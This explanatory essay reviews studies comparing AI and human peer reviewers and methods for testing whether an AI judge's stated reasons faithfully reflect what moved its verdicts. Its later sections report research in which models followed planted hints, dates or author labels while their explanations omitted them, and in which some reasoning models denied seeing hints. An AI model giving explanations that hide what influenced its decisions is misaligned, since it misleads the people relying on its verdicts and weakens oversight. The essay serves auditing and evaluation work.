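*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) reports the most favourable result for AI reviewers. King and Worthington both work at a Harvard institute that runs rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to review academics' drafts before journal submission. King told Times Higher Education that they had expected to find good justification for human reviewing, and that the service will now have to change what it does.

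King and Worthington used every eligible submission from 2019 to 2026, a total of 124 papers and 134 human reviews. The service asks reviewers to read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of constructive advice. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their reviews as high or very high quality, and former journal editors told King and Worthington that the reviews were among the best they had seen.

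Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper under two conditions. In one, it was given the manuscript and the same instructions as the human reviewers, but no tools. In the other, it was given a prompt written for an AI reviewer and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

GPT-5.5 then compared the AI and human reviews. King and Worthington chose a model from another company so that it would not be judging reviews by a related model. GPT-5.5 first decided, from the paper alone, which of seven areas applied, such as methods, framing, or figures and tables. It then ranked the two reviews overall and in each of those areas, and rated each review from 0 to 10. AI judges can favour whichever text comes first. GPT-5.5 therefore judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in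 blind comparisons*). Three former editors of leading journals also compared ten randomly chosen pairs without knowing which review the AI had written.

GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review in every pair, and the editors preferred it in 26 of their 30 judgements. The AI reviews had higher average ratings than the human reviews in all seven areas, made incorrect claims about a third as often, and cited no invented sources. Turner (2026) adds in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the AI reviews kept their lead when King and Worthington compared only reviews of similar length, and when they had the human reviews rewritten in the AI's style.

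Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, objects that the judges never saw the papers, so they may have rewarded the form of a review rather than its substance. King and Worthington later gave the AI judge the manuscript as well, and Dolan reports that it still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, which is a good answer to the objection for that judge. Musgrave also complains that nothing in the design separates a taste for AI prose from a judgement of content, but the rewritten human reviews largely do so.

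Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, raises objections that are harder to dismiss. He says that almost all the papers were quantitative, and that the editors may not have known the papers' subjects. An editor from another field can tell that a review is thorough and well organised but may not notice that its main criticism is false. The 30 human judgements also covered only ten pairs. Erz does not doubt that language models review well, and he uses them on his own papers before showing the papers to colleagues.

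An AI judge that looks reliable on single criticisms can still be far too generous to a particular reviewer. After their study, Kim and colleagues built an automatic benchmark of 78 papers in which an AI judge replaces the scientists. On single criticisms, the AI judges they tested agreed with the scientists about as often as the scientists agreed with each other. But the scientists had found that 60% of GPT-5.2's criticisms met all three standards, and on the benchmark the figure is 89%. For Gemini 3.0 Pro, the figures are 50% and 53%. GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini is therefore 36 points with the AI judge, up from 10 with the scientists.

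None of this overturns King and Worthington's result. The human editors leaned the same way as the AI judge, and the human reviews were about as strong as such reviews get. But the result concerns which review gives an author better advice. They did not test whether authors' revisions improved the papers, and Turner points out that they did not test whether AI can help editors decide what to publish. The study therefore does not measure how often an AI judge's "Pass" or "Needs work" is right.

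### Why the studies disagree

King and Worthington cite two other recent comparisons, which had opposite results. In the first, human reviewers of 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and more varied points than ChatGPT did. In the second, two editors rated reviews of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal without knowing which reviews came from AI. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. Both results could be correct, because the first is about the points reviewers raised and the second is about how good the reviews seemed to editors.

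In Fichtl and colleagues' comparison, GPT-5 covered about half of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised between them, while a single human covered about a quarter of those raised by the others. Much of this lead probably comes from the number of concerns GPT-5 raised, a median of 36 per review compared with 11 in the human reviews. When Fichtl and colleagues calculated how much GPT-5 would have covered with only as many concerns as a typical human reviewer, averaging over every possible selection of that size, most of the lead disappeared.

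Suppose, using the rates from Kim and colleagues, that 86% of GPT-5's 36 concerns and 92% of a good human reviewer's 11 are correct. The author then gets about 31 real faults and 5 false ones from the model, and 10 real faults and 1 false one from the human. Someone who wants the most real faults will prefer the model, but someone who has to answer each false one may prefer the human. Respondents to the AAAI-26 survey thought AI reviews found more technical errors but also made more.

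GPT-5 covered 46% of the human concerns that Fichtl and colleagues classed as essential, compared with 12% of the minor ones.

The models also differ in age. Interia GeekWeek's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report from November 2026, describes a new test built on a 2008 experiment in which 607 human reviewers found 27% of the methodological errors planted in three medical papers. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96%, and the weakest of the 15 models tested found more than half. The AAAI-26 system, which ran on GPT-5, had caught 64% of the errors planted in its own test papers.

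The gap between 27% and 96% exaggerates the difference between people and models. Nobody had asked the reviewers in 2008 to list every error, and many may have stopped once they found one bad enough to reject the paper. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, called the comparison a little unfair because a language model does not stop looking. The percentages don't measure false alarms. Newer models don't always do better. On Kim and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-5.4 recovered 27% of the human reviewers' best criticisms, and the older GPT-5.2 recovered 32%.

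The results also depend on the kind of paper. Fichtl and colleagues found that GPT-5 covered 52% of the human concerns for ICLR papers but only 33% for *Nature Communications* papers. Coverage by a single human reviewer also fell, from 27% to 14%. Comparing figures from different fields is therefore risky.

Two findings still conflict. Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made false criticisms about twice as often as the best human reviewer, while King and Worthington found that AI reviewers made incorrect claims a third as often as paid experts. The choice of human may partly explain the difference, because Kim and colleagues used the best of up to three, chosen by the same scientist who rated the criticisms. Kim and colleagues' figures are better evidence on whether stated faults are real, because scientists from the field judged each criticism, but King and Worthington's come from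 a more recent model.

### Checking a stated fault against the document

The officer can't tell from an average whether a particular fault is real, but she can check it against the document. She splits the explanation into single claims, finds the passage that bears on each, and marks the claim as true, false, already answered or trivial. Suppose the tool returns this about the consultant's report: "The method is not described. The findings rest on twelve interviews, all with people who finished the training, so the conclusion that participants liked it is too broad. A heading in the cost table is misspelt."

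| Claim | What the report contains | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The method is not described | A diagram of the method on page 3 | False |
| There were twelve interviews | The same number on page 4 | True |
| All were with people who finished | A statement to that effect on page 4 | True |
| The conclusion is too broad | A sentence on page 9 that limits it to those who finished | Already answered |
| A heading is misspelt | The misspelling on page 8 | Trivial |

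The three sentences contain five claims, one of which is only implied by the word "so". The number of interviews and the choice of people are facts about the report, while the complaint about the conclusion is an inference from those facts. The inference needs to be marked separately because it can be wrong even if the facts are right. The consultant has already answered the complaint on page 9, though she may want to move her answer somewhere more prominent.

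Claims that something is missing take the most work to check. The officer can refute one with a single passage, but to confirm it she has to search the whole document, including figures and appendices, and allow for different wording. Automatic checks can go wrong if they cover only part of the document. Li and colleagues used a program to test whether the additions reviewers asked for were already in the paper, but they had first removed the appendices and the related work section. A request for something in an appendix would therefore have counted as a useful suggestion.

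A second review tool is a poor substitute for finding the passage a criticism refers to, because two tools that agree may be making the same mistake. Kim and colleagues compared pairs of criticisms of the same paper from different reviewers. The two criticisms made the same point 21% of the time when both reviewers were AI models, compared with 3% when both were human.

People will disagree most about when to mark a fault "trivial". The scientists in Kim and colleagues' study gave the same rating for significance only 60% of the time. It helps to ask whether fixing the fault could raise the score on any criterion in the rubric. Correcting the misspelt heading could not raise the score unless the council marks spelling.

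One true and serious fault can justify "Needs work" even if every other claim in the explanation is false, and it often will under a rule that requires a minimum on every criterion. The officer should therefore not simply count the marks.

Looking up each sentence of the summary in the document will expose errors but not omissions, so the document's main points also need to be looked up in the summary. Li and colleagues score summaries automatically by cutting the paper into overlapping passages and adding up the summary's similarity to the five passages it most resembles. GPT-5.2's summaries scored 4.46 out of 5, and those by human experts scored 4.21. But because only the five closest passages count, a summary can score well and leave out everything else.

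To find omissions, the officer has to start from the document. Before she reads the summary, she can write down the report's question, data, method, main findings and the limits the consultant set on those findings, then look for each in the summary. "Participants liked the training" is accurate as far as it goes, but it leaves out that the consultant interviewed only those who finished.

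## How can one test whether a stated reason moved the verdict?

The tool's verdict on the consultant's report was "Needs work: the method is not described." The council officer can test whether the missing description moved that verdict by having one added, changing nothing else, and running the report through the tool again. Most tests of explanations build on the idea that a stated reason is part of the real basis of a verdict if changing what it refers to, and nothing else, would change the verdict or its probability.

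The probability of each verdict matters because an AI judge can give different verdicts on the same text. Suppose a tool rates a report "Needs work" and gives the missing method as its reason. It returns that verdict in 80% of runs on the original report and in 40% of runs once the method is added. The missing method clearly affected the verdict, but a single run on each version would give the same verdict 44% of the time.

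If removing a feature changes the verdict, that is evidence that the feature mattered, but an unchanged verdict does not prove that it didn't. In the housing case from Arunkumar V, the family's assets and its home each barred admission, so removing only one would not have changed the refusal.

Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn the idea into a measure. They change one concept in a question, such as the applicants' genders, hold the rest fixed, and compare the model's answers before and after. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another:

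D = Σ P(*v* | *x′*) log [P(*v* | *x′*) / P(*v* | *x*)]

Here *x* is the original text, *x′* the edited one, and the sum runs over the possible verdicts *v*. If the share of "Needs work" falls from 80% to 40%, D is 0.38; if it falls only to 78%, D is 0.001. Matton and colleagues average D over the alternative values of the concept to get its causal effect. They also count how often the model's explanations imply that the concept mattered. Their faithfulness score is the correlation between these two numbers across all the concepts in a question.

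In one paper's opening example, GPT-3.5 had to say which of two applicants was better qualified to be a nurse. Over 100 trials, it preferred a 26-year-old woman to a 54-year-old man 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the genders and changed nothing else, it preferred the 54-year-old, now a woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited skills, character and age, but never gender.

A single correlation between the causal effects of concepts and how often explanations mention them can hide the omission of an influential concept. One question in the study describes a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asks which is incompetent. GPT-3.5's explanations scored a fairly high 0.72, although only 2% of them cited the men's wealth. Wealth had a causal effect of 0.28, not far below the 0.37 for what the men were doing. An auditor should therefore check the effect and mention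 rate of each concept separately.

### Changing a cue

A cue is information the judge can see that has no bearing on the document's quality, such as the author's name. Cues are convenient for testing because one can change them and leave the document the same.

Let *x* be the document and the rubric, *c* the cue, *V* the verdict and *E* the explanation. Let φ(*E*) be some measurable property of the explanation, such as its length or how much it praises the author. Tapwal and colleagues call a judge cue-invariant if, with *x* fixed, two conditions hold:

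P(*V* | *x*, *c*) = P(*V* | *x*)

𝔼[φ(*E*) | *x*, *c*] = 𝔼[φ(*E*) | *x*]

The two conditions are that the cue changes neither the distribution of verdicts nor the average of any measured property of the explanations. A judge can meet the first condition and fail the second. For example, it might pass a short report under either a professor's or a student's name, but call it "concise" under the professor's and "thin but adequate" under the student's.

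Tapwal and colleagues test this by showing a judge the same two summaries under five conditions: with no labels, with true source labels, with the labels swapped, with a credible but uninformative badge, and with swapped labels that they correct after the judge answers.

Cue invariance has been described as necessary for reliable explanations but not sufficient. A judge that ignores the author and marks every report by its length passes the test, whatever reasons it gives. A judge can also fail the test and still explain its verdict faithfully. Suppose it writes, "Needs work: the author has no track record", and the author's record did lower the mark. Cue invariance therefore tests whether the judge decides on permitted grounds. To test the explanation, one also has to check whether it mentions a cue that moved the verdict.

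Tapwal and colleagues start from a different condition, which they call a standard formalisation of faithfulness. It requires that, given all the relevant evidence in the document, the explanation carry no further information about the verdict. Taken literally, almost any judge with some randomness would fail. If an explanation lists three faults, that run probably ended in "Needs work", however faithful the list is. They consider the condition too hard to check directly and sensibly use cue invariance instead.

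### Two hundred reports and one swapped label

Suppose the council has 200 reports, each labelled as the work of either a well-known university or an unknown firm. A tester runs the tool on each report twice with its own label, then once with the other label. She compares the second and third verdicts with the first.

| Compared with the first run | Same verdict | Different verdict |
|---|---|---|
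| Plain rerun | 188 | 12 |
| Author label swapped | 160 | 40 |

The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when only the cue changes. In this test the cue is the label, and 40 of 200 verdicts changed when the label did, or 20%. In the plain rerun, with nothing altered, 6% of the verdicts also changed, so the tester can attribute only the excess of 14 percentage points to the label. With 200 reports, the margin of error on that excess is about 6 points either way.

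She then reads the explanations for the 40 changed verdicts. Two mention the label, so the *acknowledgement rate* is 5%.

These counts do not show which flips the label caused. About 12 verdicts would probably have changed anyway, and a report that flipped by chance looks the same as one that flipped because of its label. The number of reports the label affected is not necessarily 28, either. A borderline report might pass half the time under one label and 90% of the time under the other. Two runs under the first label would disagree half the time, and so would one run under each label (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.5). The second label raises the chance of a pass by 40 points without adding to the expected number of flips. To find out whether the label affects a single report, the tester has to run it many times under each label and compare the pass rates.

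The direction of the flips helps distinguish a preference from chance, which should turn passes into fails about as often as fails into passes. If 34 of the 40 flips favoured the university, that would be strong evidence of a preference for it, though it still wouldn't show which reports the preference affected.

A test still needs a control when the randomness is turned off. Tapwal and colleagues ran their judges at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model return the same output every time. Rerunning the same prompt would then flip few verdicts or none. But the verdict on a borderline report may still flip after any small change to the prompt, such as a different file number. At temperature 0, a harmless change of that kind is therefore a better control than a plain rerun.

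The 5% also needs careful interpretation. If the label caused 28 of the flips and both mentions are among them, the rate for those 28 is 7%, so chance flips cannot account for a figure this low. But with only 40 explanations, the true rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 17%. Someone also has to read the mentions, because "the author's reputation played no part" contains the label but denies its influence. And if a tool named the author in every explanation, the officer would learn nothing from its 100% acknowledgement rate. A more informative test is whether explanations mention the cue more often when it has a larger effect. Siegel and colleagues (2024) use a correlation of this kind.

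Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, object that a model may not recognise that the cue influences it, and so should not be expected to report it. This is a fair objection to calling the model dishonest, but the explanation is still flawed because it leaves out what moved the verdict, whether or not the model could have known.

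### Editing the document

A cue test covers only influences from outside the document. Testing the influence of the document's own features requires a *counterfactual edit*, a controlled change to one feature of the text.

Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues (2023), in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations*, insert words into a model's input and, when the answer changes, check whether the explanation mentions them. In one of their examples, a model has to decide whether "a tall person in a suit" fits a description of a man in a black suit playing an instrument. It answers "neutral", because not all men are tall. When they change the phrase to "a tall person in a blue suit", the model answers "contradiction" and explains, "A man is not a tall person." They count this explanation as unfaithful because it doesn't mention "blue", the word that changed the answer.

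In a review tool, a tester might insert "preliminary" before "findings". If the verdict drops from "Pass" to "Needs work" but the explanation cites only problems with the sources, it omits the edit that seems to have changed the verdict. As with cues, the tester would need reruns to rule out chance.

The share of explanations that such a test flags as unfaithful depends on how hard the tester searches. For one of their models on one dataset, Atanasova and colleagues caught 23% of the explanations with random insertions, 26% with a program trained to find effective ones, and 35% with both. They warn against reading these figures as overall rates of unfaithfulness. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) uses a language model to write 20 insertions for each input, so its rates are hard to compare with theirs.

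The inserted word may also change the answer indirectly, by drawing the model's attention to another part of the text, and the explanation could then be right to cite that part instead. Atanasova and colleagues expect this to be rare with insertions, and argue that the explanation should mention the inserted word anyway because adding it changed the answer. Matton and colleagues also note that the test examines the explanation given for the edited text, which may be more or less faithful than the one given for the original.

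The officer wants to know what moved the verdict on the original document, so she should edit what the explanation of that verdict cites. For the consultant's report, she needs two new versions, one with two added pages on the method and one with two added pages on something that should not matter, such as the history of the job-training scheme. If the pass rate rises only with the pages on the method, the missing method moved the verdict. If it rises equally with both, the judge was responding to length.

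Matton and colleagues automate the work with a second language model, which lists the concepts in a question and rewrites the question with one of them removed or replaced. They then collect 50 answers to each version. With so few answers, a difference between two versions has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points when the answers are almost evenly split. They therefore estimate all the effects together in a statistical model, which assumes that similar concepts have effects of similar size throughout a dataset. This makes the estimates steadier, but it can pull the estimate for a truly unusual case towards the average.

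The edits can go wrong. Matton and colleagues report that the second model sometimes makes mistakes, and that their method does not always handle concepts that tend to occur together. For example, a description of the consultant's method would include whom she interviewed, which could also raise her score for sources. The pass rate would rise, but the officer could not tell which criterion was responsible.

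### Keeping only the cited passages

If the reasons in an explanation are enough to account for a verdict, the judge should reach the same verdict when given only those reasons. Atanasova and colleagues test this by building a new input from the explanation. In one example, a model was asked whether people talking outside a building were having a chat before work. It answered "neutral" and explained that "just because people are talking does not mean they are having a chat." When given only "People are talking" and "They are having a chat," it answered that the second follows from the first, which contradicts its explanation.

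The test flagged up to 40% of explanations on one dataset and less than 15% on another, and the researchers could not build suitable inputs for a third. Parcalabescu and Frank attribute such differences to the dataset-specific rules for building the inputs.

This test has a more basic weakness for documents. If the officer sends the tool only the three paragraphs that its explanation cites, she may well get "Needs work" again, but this time because three paragraphs are not a report. The test also can't be applied to a reason like "the method is not described", which cites no passage to keep.

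Some researchers avoid the problem by working from the explanation alone. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) prints prompts in which a model reads an explanation as if it were the source text and answers the question from it. A model then edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer, and the question is asked again. For a review tool, one would replace "the method is not described" with "the method is fully described" and see whether the verdict changes. It almost certainly would, because any competent judge can tell which verdict a complaint supports. The change would show only that the explanation fits the verdict, which is also true of a rationalisation.

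Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, use a more demanding check, which tests a model's claims about the input against its own verdicts. If a review tool rewrites a report and says the new version would pass, the officer can submit that version in a fresh session and see whether it does. Madsen and colleagues found that the results depended on the kind of explanation, the model and the task, so a tool whose explanations pass this check on one kind of document may fail it on another.

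### Predicting verdicts on altered documents

An explanation should also help a reader predict the tool's later verdicts. If the tool fails a report for not describing its method, a reader will expect it to fail a similar report with the same gap and to be more lenient once the gap is filled.

Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, test whether such expectations come true. A language model writes several new questions related to an explanation. People read the explanation and judge which answer, if any, it implies for each question. The original model then answers the same questions. *Precision* is the share of implied answers that match the original model's actual answers. *Generality* measures the variety of questions to which the explanation applies.

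GPT-4, for example, answered that it was hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because people in Morocco, a mostly Muslim country, do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect the same answer about pork belly, but GPT-4 answered that pork belly was not hard to find. The explanation was sensible and factually sound, but it misled the reader about how the model would answer.

On questions with two possible answers, precision was about 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Precision was unrelated to how convincing people found the explanations. Writing the reasoning before the answer did not give substantially better results than explaining the answer afterwards. To check that the test could detect bad explanations, Chen and colleagues made a model justify answers it had not chosen, and precision fell from 83% to 38%.

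One of their tasks was to choose the better of two replies to a user, which is close to what an AI judge does. People agreed less about what an explanation implied on this task than on the factual questions, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.27 compared with 0.50. Explanations of quality judgements may be vaguer. The test barely penalises vague explanations, because it discards every question for which the explanation implies no answer. For example, "The report falls short of the expected standard" implies nothing about any altered report, so it can never produce a wrong prediction. Generality therefore has to be read alongside precision.

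A reader may also predict well without the explanation. For example, most people would guess that a report with no method will fail. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) therefore has readers predict in two phases, to see whether the explanations improve their predictions. This design is better because only the improvement can be credited to the explanation.

An explanation can improve readers' predictions of the verdicts even when the stated reason did not move the verdict. For example, reports that describe their method are usually longer. If the judge marks by length but cites missing methods, readers who believe the explanation will still predict many verdicts correctly. To separate the effect of length from the effect of describing a method, the altered documents have to include short reports with a method and long reports without one.

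### Tampering with the written reasoning

When a model writes out its reasoning before the verdict, a tester can change the reasoning and leave the document alone. Lanham and colleagues did this in four ways in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They cut the reasoning short and asked for the answer. They had a language model insert a mistake, then let the original model continue from there. They reworded the beginning to check whether the exact wording carried information that a reader would miss. They also replaced the reasoning with a row of dots.

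Suppose the judge's reasoning on the consultant's report includes "the report does not describe its method". The tester changes this to "the report describes its method in detail" and lets the judge continue from there. If the judge still gives "Needs work" as often as before, the sentence probably did not affect the verdict. If the verdict changes to "Pass", the sentence did affect it.

If the verdict stays the same after a false sentence is inserted into the model's reasoning, the original reasoning could still accurately explain why the report fails. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that the test assumes the model needs the reasoning to get the answer. When the question is easy or the report has an obvious fatal flaw, the model may work out the answer from the text again, and it may notice that the inserted sentence is false.

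A changed verdict is also inconclusive, because tampering with the reasoning tests only the step from the reasoning to the verdict, not the step from the document to the reasoning. If the AI wrote the damning sentence because the report was short, tampering with that sentence still changes the verdict, and the reasoning passes the test even though it never mentions length. The test therefore needs to be combined with a cue test or an edit of the document.

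The tester also has to read the reasoning and put a changed version back into the model, which is impossible if the tool hides the reasoning.

### Do the tests measure faithfulness at all?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all of these tests measure only self-consistency, not faithfulness, because they compare a model's outputs with one another. A model could produce its answers and explanations by different internal processes and still give consistent outputs. Self-consistency would then be necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

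To support the argument, the researchers ran eight existing tests on 11 models and five tasks, with 100 examples for each. On one task, the share of a Llama 2 model's explanations that counted as faithful was 65% by the insertion test and 1% by a test with a biasing cue. This gap arises partly because the first test examines explanations written after the answer and the second examines reasoning written before it. But results for GPT-2, an old and weak model, show that the tests themselves also contribute. GPT-2 hardly reacted to the changes, so on the same task it scored 100% where a stable answer counts as faithful and 0% where a stable answer counts as unfaithful. The results of the existing tests also varied widely from run to run when the researchers repeated them three times on a smaller set of models.

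The tests also give conflicting results on the effect of model size. According to *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024), Lanham and colleagues found that larger models tended to be less faithful to their reasoning. Parcalabescu and Frank found no trend with size, though their largest model had only 40 billion parameters.

Parcalabescu and Frank propose their own measure, CC-SHAP. It estimates how much each word of the input contributed to the answer by hiding random subsets of words and recording how the answer's probability changes. It does the same for the explanation and compares the two patterns on a scale from −1 to 1. A judge whose verdict depended on the author's name and whose explanation depended on the method section would score low, even if no one had thought to test the author's name. On the task where the Llama model's results ranged from 1% to 65%,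 all 11 models scored between −0.11 and 0.18, so the patterns barely matched. The measure takes about four minutes per example and needs the model's probabilities, which many commercial services do not provide. Parcalabescu and Frank say that it, too, measures self-consistency.

Researchers test models from the outside largely because they can't use most methods that examine a model's internals. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) attributes this to the models' size and their owners' secrecy.

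The objection is right about tests that only feed an explanation back to the model, but it goes too far when it covers controlled edits. Parcalabescu and Frank do extend it that far, since they include the work of Matton and colleagues among studies that remain at the level of self-consistency. "The missing method moved the verdict" is a claim about cause and effect. If adding the method raises the pass rate and adding two irrelevant pages does not, the claim is true, whatever happens inside the model. A clinical trial can likewise show that a drug works before anyone knows how. Such an edit doesn't show the officer how the model reached its verdict, so she cannot be sure that the same reason would matter in a very different report.

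### Does the tone match the score?

Checking whether a review agrees with its score takes much less work. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) have a language model read a review and award one point if the review's tone matches the rating and another if its reasons support the rating. They used this measure, along with the review's length, its date and two other criteria, to select good human reviews from a conference. It would be a poor test of faithfulness, and they did not offer it as one.

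A low score is evidence that the text does not account for the verdict, as when a review is full of praise but ends in "Needs work". A high score is only weak evidence that the stated reason moved the verdict, because a model that writes a reason to fit a verdict it has already given will also produce matching text.

Preiss and Yang (2026), in *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers*, show how a review's text and score can change together under an outside influence. Models reviewed 98 health research papers and scored them from 1 to 4, first without help and then with a suggested score, the rounded average of human experts' scores. The models did not simply copy the suggestion. In a test of all four possible suggestions, the final score matched the suggestion 32% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if the models had ignored it.

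In the setting Preiss and Yang analysed most closely, 68 reviews had originally scored the paper too low, and the suggested score corrected 31 of them. In the corrected reviews, the share of sentences about strengths minus the share about weaknesses rose by a median of 12.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points where the score stayed too low. The papers themselves had not changed. The sentences were labelled automatically, which may have introduced errors. The suggested score was also good, so it may have led the model to real strengths. But a reader of a corrected review would see favourable text and a favourable score, with no sign that the suggested score had influenced both.

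Preiss and Yang recommend judging such systems by whether the text moves in the direction of the target score. That makes sense if the aim is a coherent review, but an auditor who wants to know what the verdict is based on has reason to worry when the text follows a number supplied from outside. In the test with 200 reports, all 38 explanations that leave out the author label could score two out of two.

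## Do AI judges admit what moved their verdicts?

In the invented test with 200 reports, only two of the 40 explanations for changed verdicts mentioned the author label. Tests on real AI judges have often found even fewer mentions. In several, a label changed a large share of the verdicts and no explanation mentioned it. But some of the most striking figures come from experiments that cannot separate the effect of a label's content from the effect of having a label, and nearly all the judges were small or old models.

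The best-known early studies planted hints in questions, not in documents. *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025) summarises two of them. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) biased models towards a particular answer and found that the written reasoning argued for that answer without revealing the bias. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, by putting the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. The models often followed the hint, but their reasoning rarely acknowledged it. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models used a hint but denied seeing one.

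Reasoning models still seem better at admitting what influenced their answers than models that answer directly. In *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, Chua and Evans (2025) added cues to multiple-choice exam questions. They rightly counted only the cases where the cue had influenced the answer, since otherwise there was no influence to report. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, described the influence in 59% of those cases, compared with 7% for a non-reasoning model from the same company.

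The 59% may not hold for other kinds of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) points out that Chua and Evans used only hints that test whether a model goes along with the user. It also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1, given 445 logic puzzles, acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. Perhaps a model has to mention a bad hint to argue against it but has no need to mention one that agrees with its answer. A review tool with the same pattern would leave out most of the cues that the judge went along with, which are the ones the council officer most needs to know about.

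The officer may also see less than these researchers did, because a review tool may hide the model's working. She would then miss any cue that appears in the working but not in the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies this gap between working and answer in models that anyone can download.

### Dates, sources and degrees

*The Silent Judge* applied the test, previously used on exam questions, to AI judges. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash compared 100 pairs of answers to factual questions, taken from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of short stories. Below each pair, the researchers added an invented sentence about each text, for example that one dated from 2025 and the other from 1950. They then swapped the two sentences and asked the models again.

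GPT-4o picked the first answer 72% of the time when that answer had the 2025 label and 42% when it had the 1950 label. Neither model mentioned the labels in any of its explanations, which cited clarity, fluency or completeness instead.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, extended the test to six judges and six kinds of label: the text's source and date, and its author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. They again used 100 pairs per dataset and condition. The two papers share three authors, and the later one repeats GPT-4o's results for the date labels, so it does not independently confirm those results. The table gives the results on stories for two of the six kinds of label.

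| Judge | Shift towards "2025" (points) | Explanations that mention the date | Shift towards "educated" (points) | Explanations that mention education |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

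Marioriyad and colleagues define the shift as the share of verdicts that flipped, but they report the difference between two selection rates, in percentage points. GPT-4o's shift on factual answers is 30, which is 72 minus 42. Some verdicts may have flipped towards the newer label and others towards the older one, and opposite flips cancel out in the difference. From these two rates alone, the share of GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers that flipped could be anywhere from 30% to 86%.

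The difference is the better measure of a preference. With 100 pairs, its margin of error is roughly 5 to 15 points, depending on how many verdicts flipped. Shifts of 30 or 71 are well beyond chance, but many of the single-digit shifts may be due to chance.

On factual answers, Qwen3-235B and Gemma 3 mentioned the date more often. Qwen mentioned it in 57% of its explanations and Gemma in 46%, but the date still shifted their verdicts by 32 and 37 points respectively. The mention rates cover all explanations, including those for pairs whose verdict the date did not change, so they don't show how often a model mentioned the date when it had changed the verdict.

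Models also mention factors that have little or no effect on their verdicts. Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations of factual verdicts and Gemma in 25%, but swapping the ethnicity labels shifted Qwen's verdicts by only 3 points and Gemma's by 0. An auditor who only counted mentions would have suspected Qwen of ethnic bias and missed Claude 3 Haiku's very large bias by date.

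Some of these labels can be relevant to judging a factual answer. A medical answer from 1950 may well be out of date, and an expert is more likely to be right than an unknown source. GPT-4o's verdicts on factual answers shifted by 18 points between "expert" and "unknown" but by only 7 between "human" and "unknown", which is roughly how a sensible reader might use such labels. This is a fair defence of the verdicts on factual answers, but not of explanations that leave the label out. The defence is much weaker for stories, where a date or a degree should hardly matter and where the judges mentioned the labels least often. Qwen mentioned education 76% of the time on factual answers but only 13% of the time on stories, where its verdicts shifted by 74 points.

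The prompt may have encouraged the judge to leave the date out of its reasons. It told the judge to consider correctness and clarity, then give its choice followed by a brief reason. The judge was therefore explaining a choice it had already made, and the prompt had supplied two acceptable grounds for it. The experiment therefore measures what a judge mentions unprompted in a short justification. A judge asked directly whether the date had affected its choice might answer differently, but that answer might not be true.

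AI judges admit some of their biases. According to *Justice or Prejudice?* (2024), they openly favoured answers with citations, even when the citations were fake. Citations look like a sign of quality, so a judge can give them as a reason without seeming to do anything wrong. That explanation may accurately describe what moved the verdict, but the verdict is still bad.

### True labels, false labels and meaningless badges

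A label can change a verdict through its content or just by being present. Tapwal and colleagues used five labelling conditions, which let us distinguish these two effects.

The judges were five small models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each judge compared two summaries of the same document, one labeled as written by a language model and the other as produced by a traditional program that extracts sentences. In most of the experiments, both summaries actually came from the same language model and differed only in wording. Two people who checked 100 of the pairs called 94 and 92 of them ties, so "tie" was nearly always the right verdict.

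The table shows how often, in 1,000 comparisons, each judge preferred summary 1 when it gave a verdict directly and a brief reason afterwards.

| Judge | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Meaningless badge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
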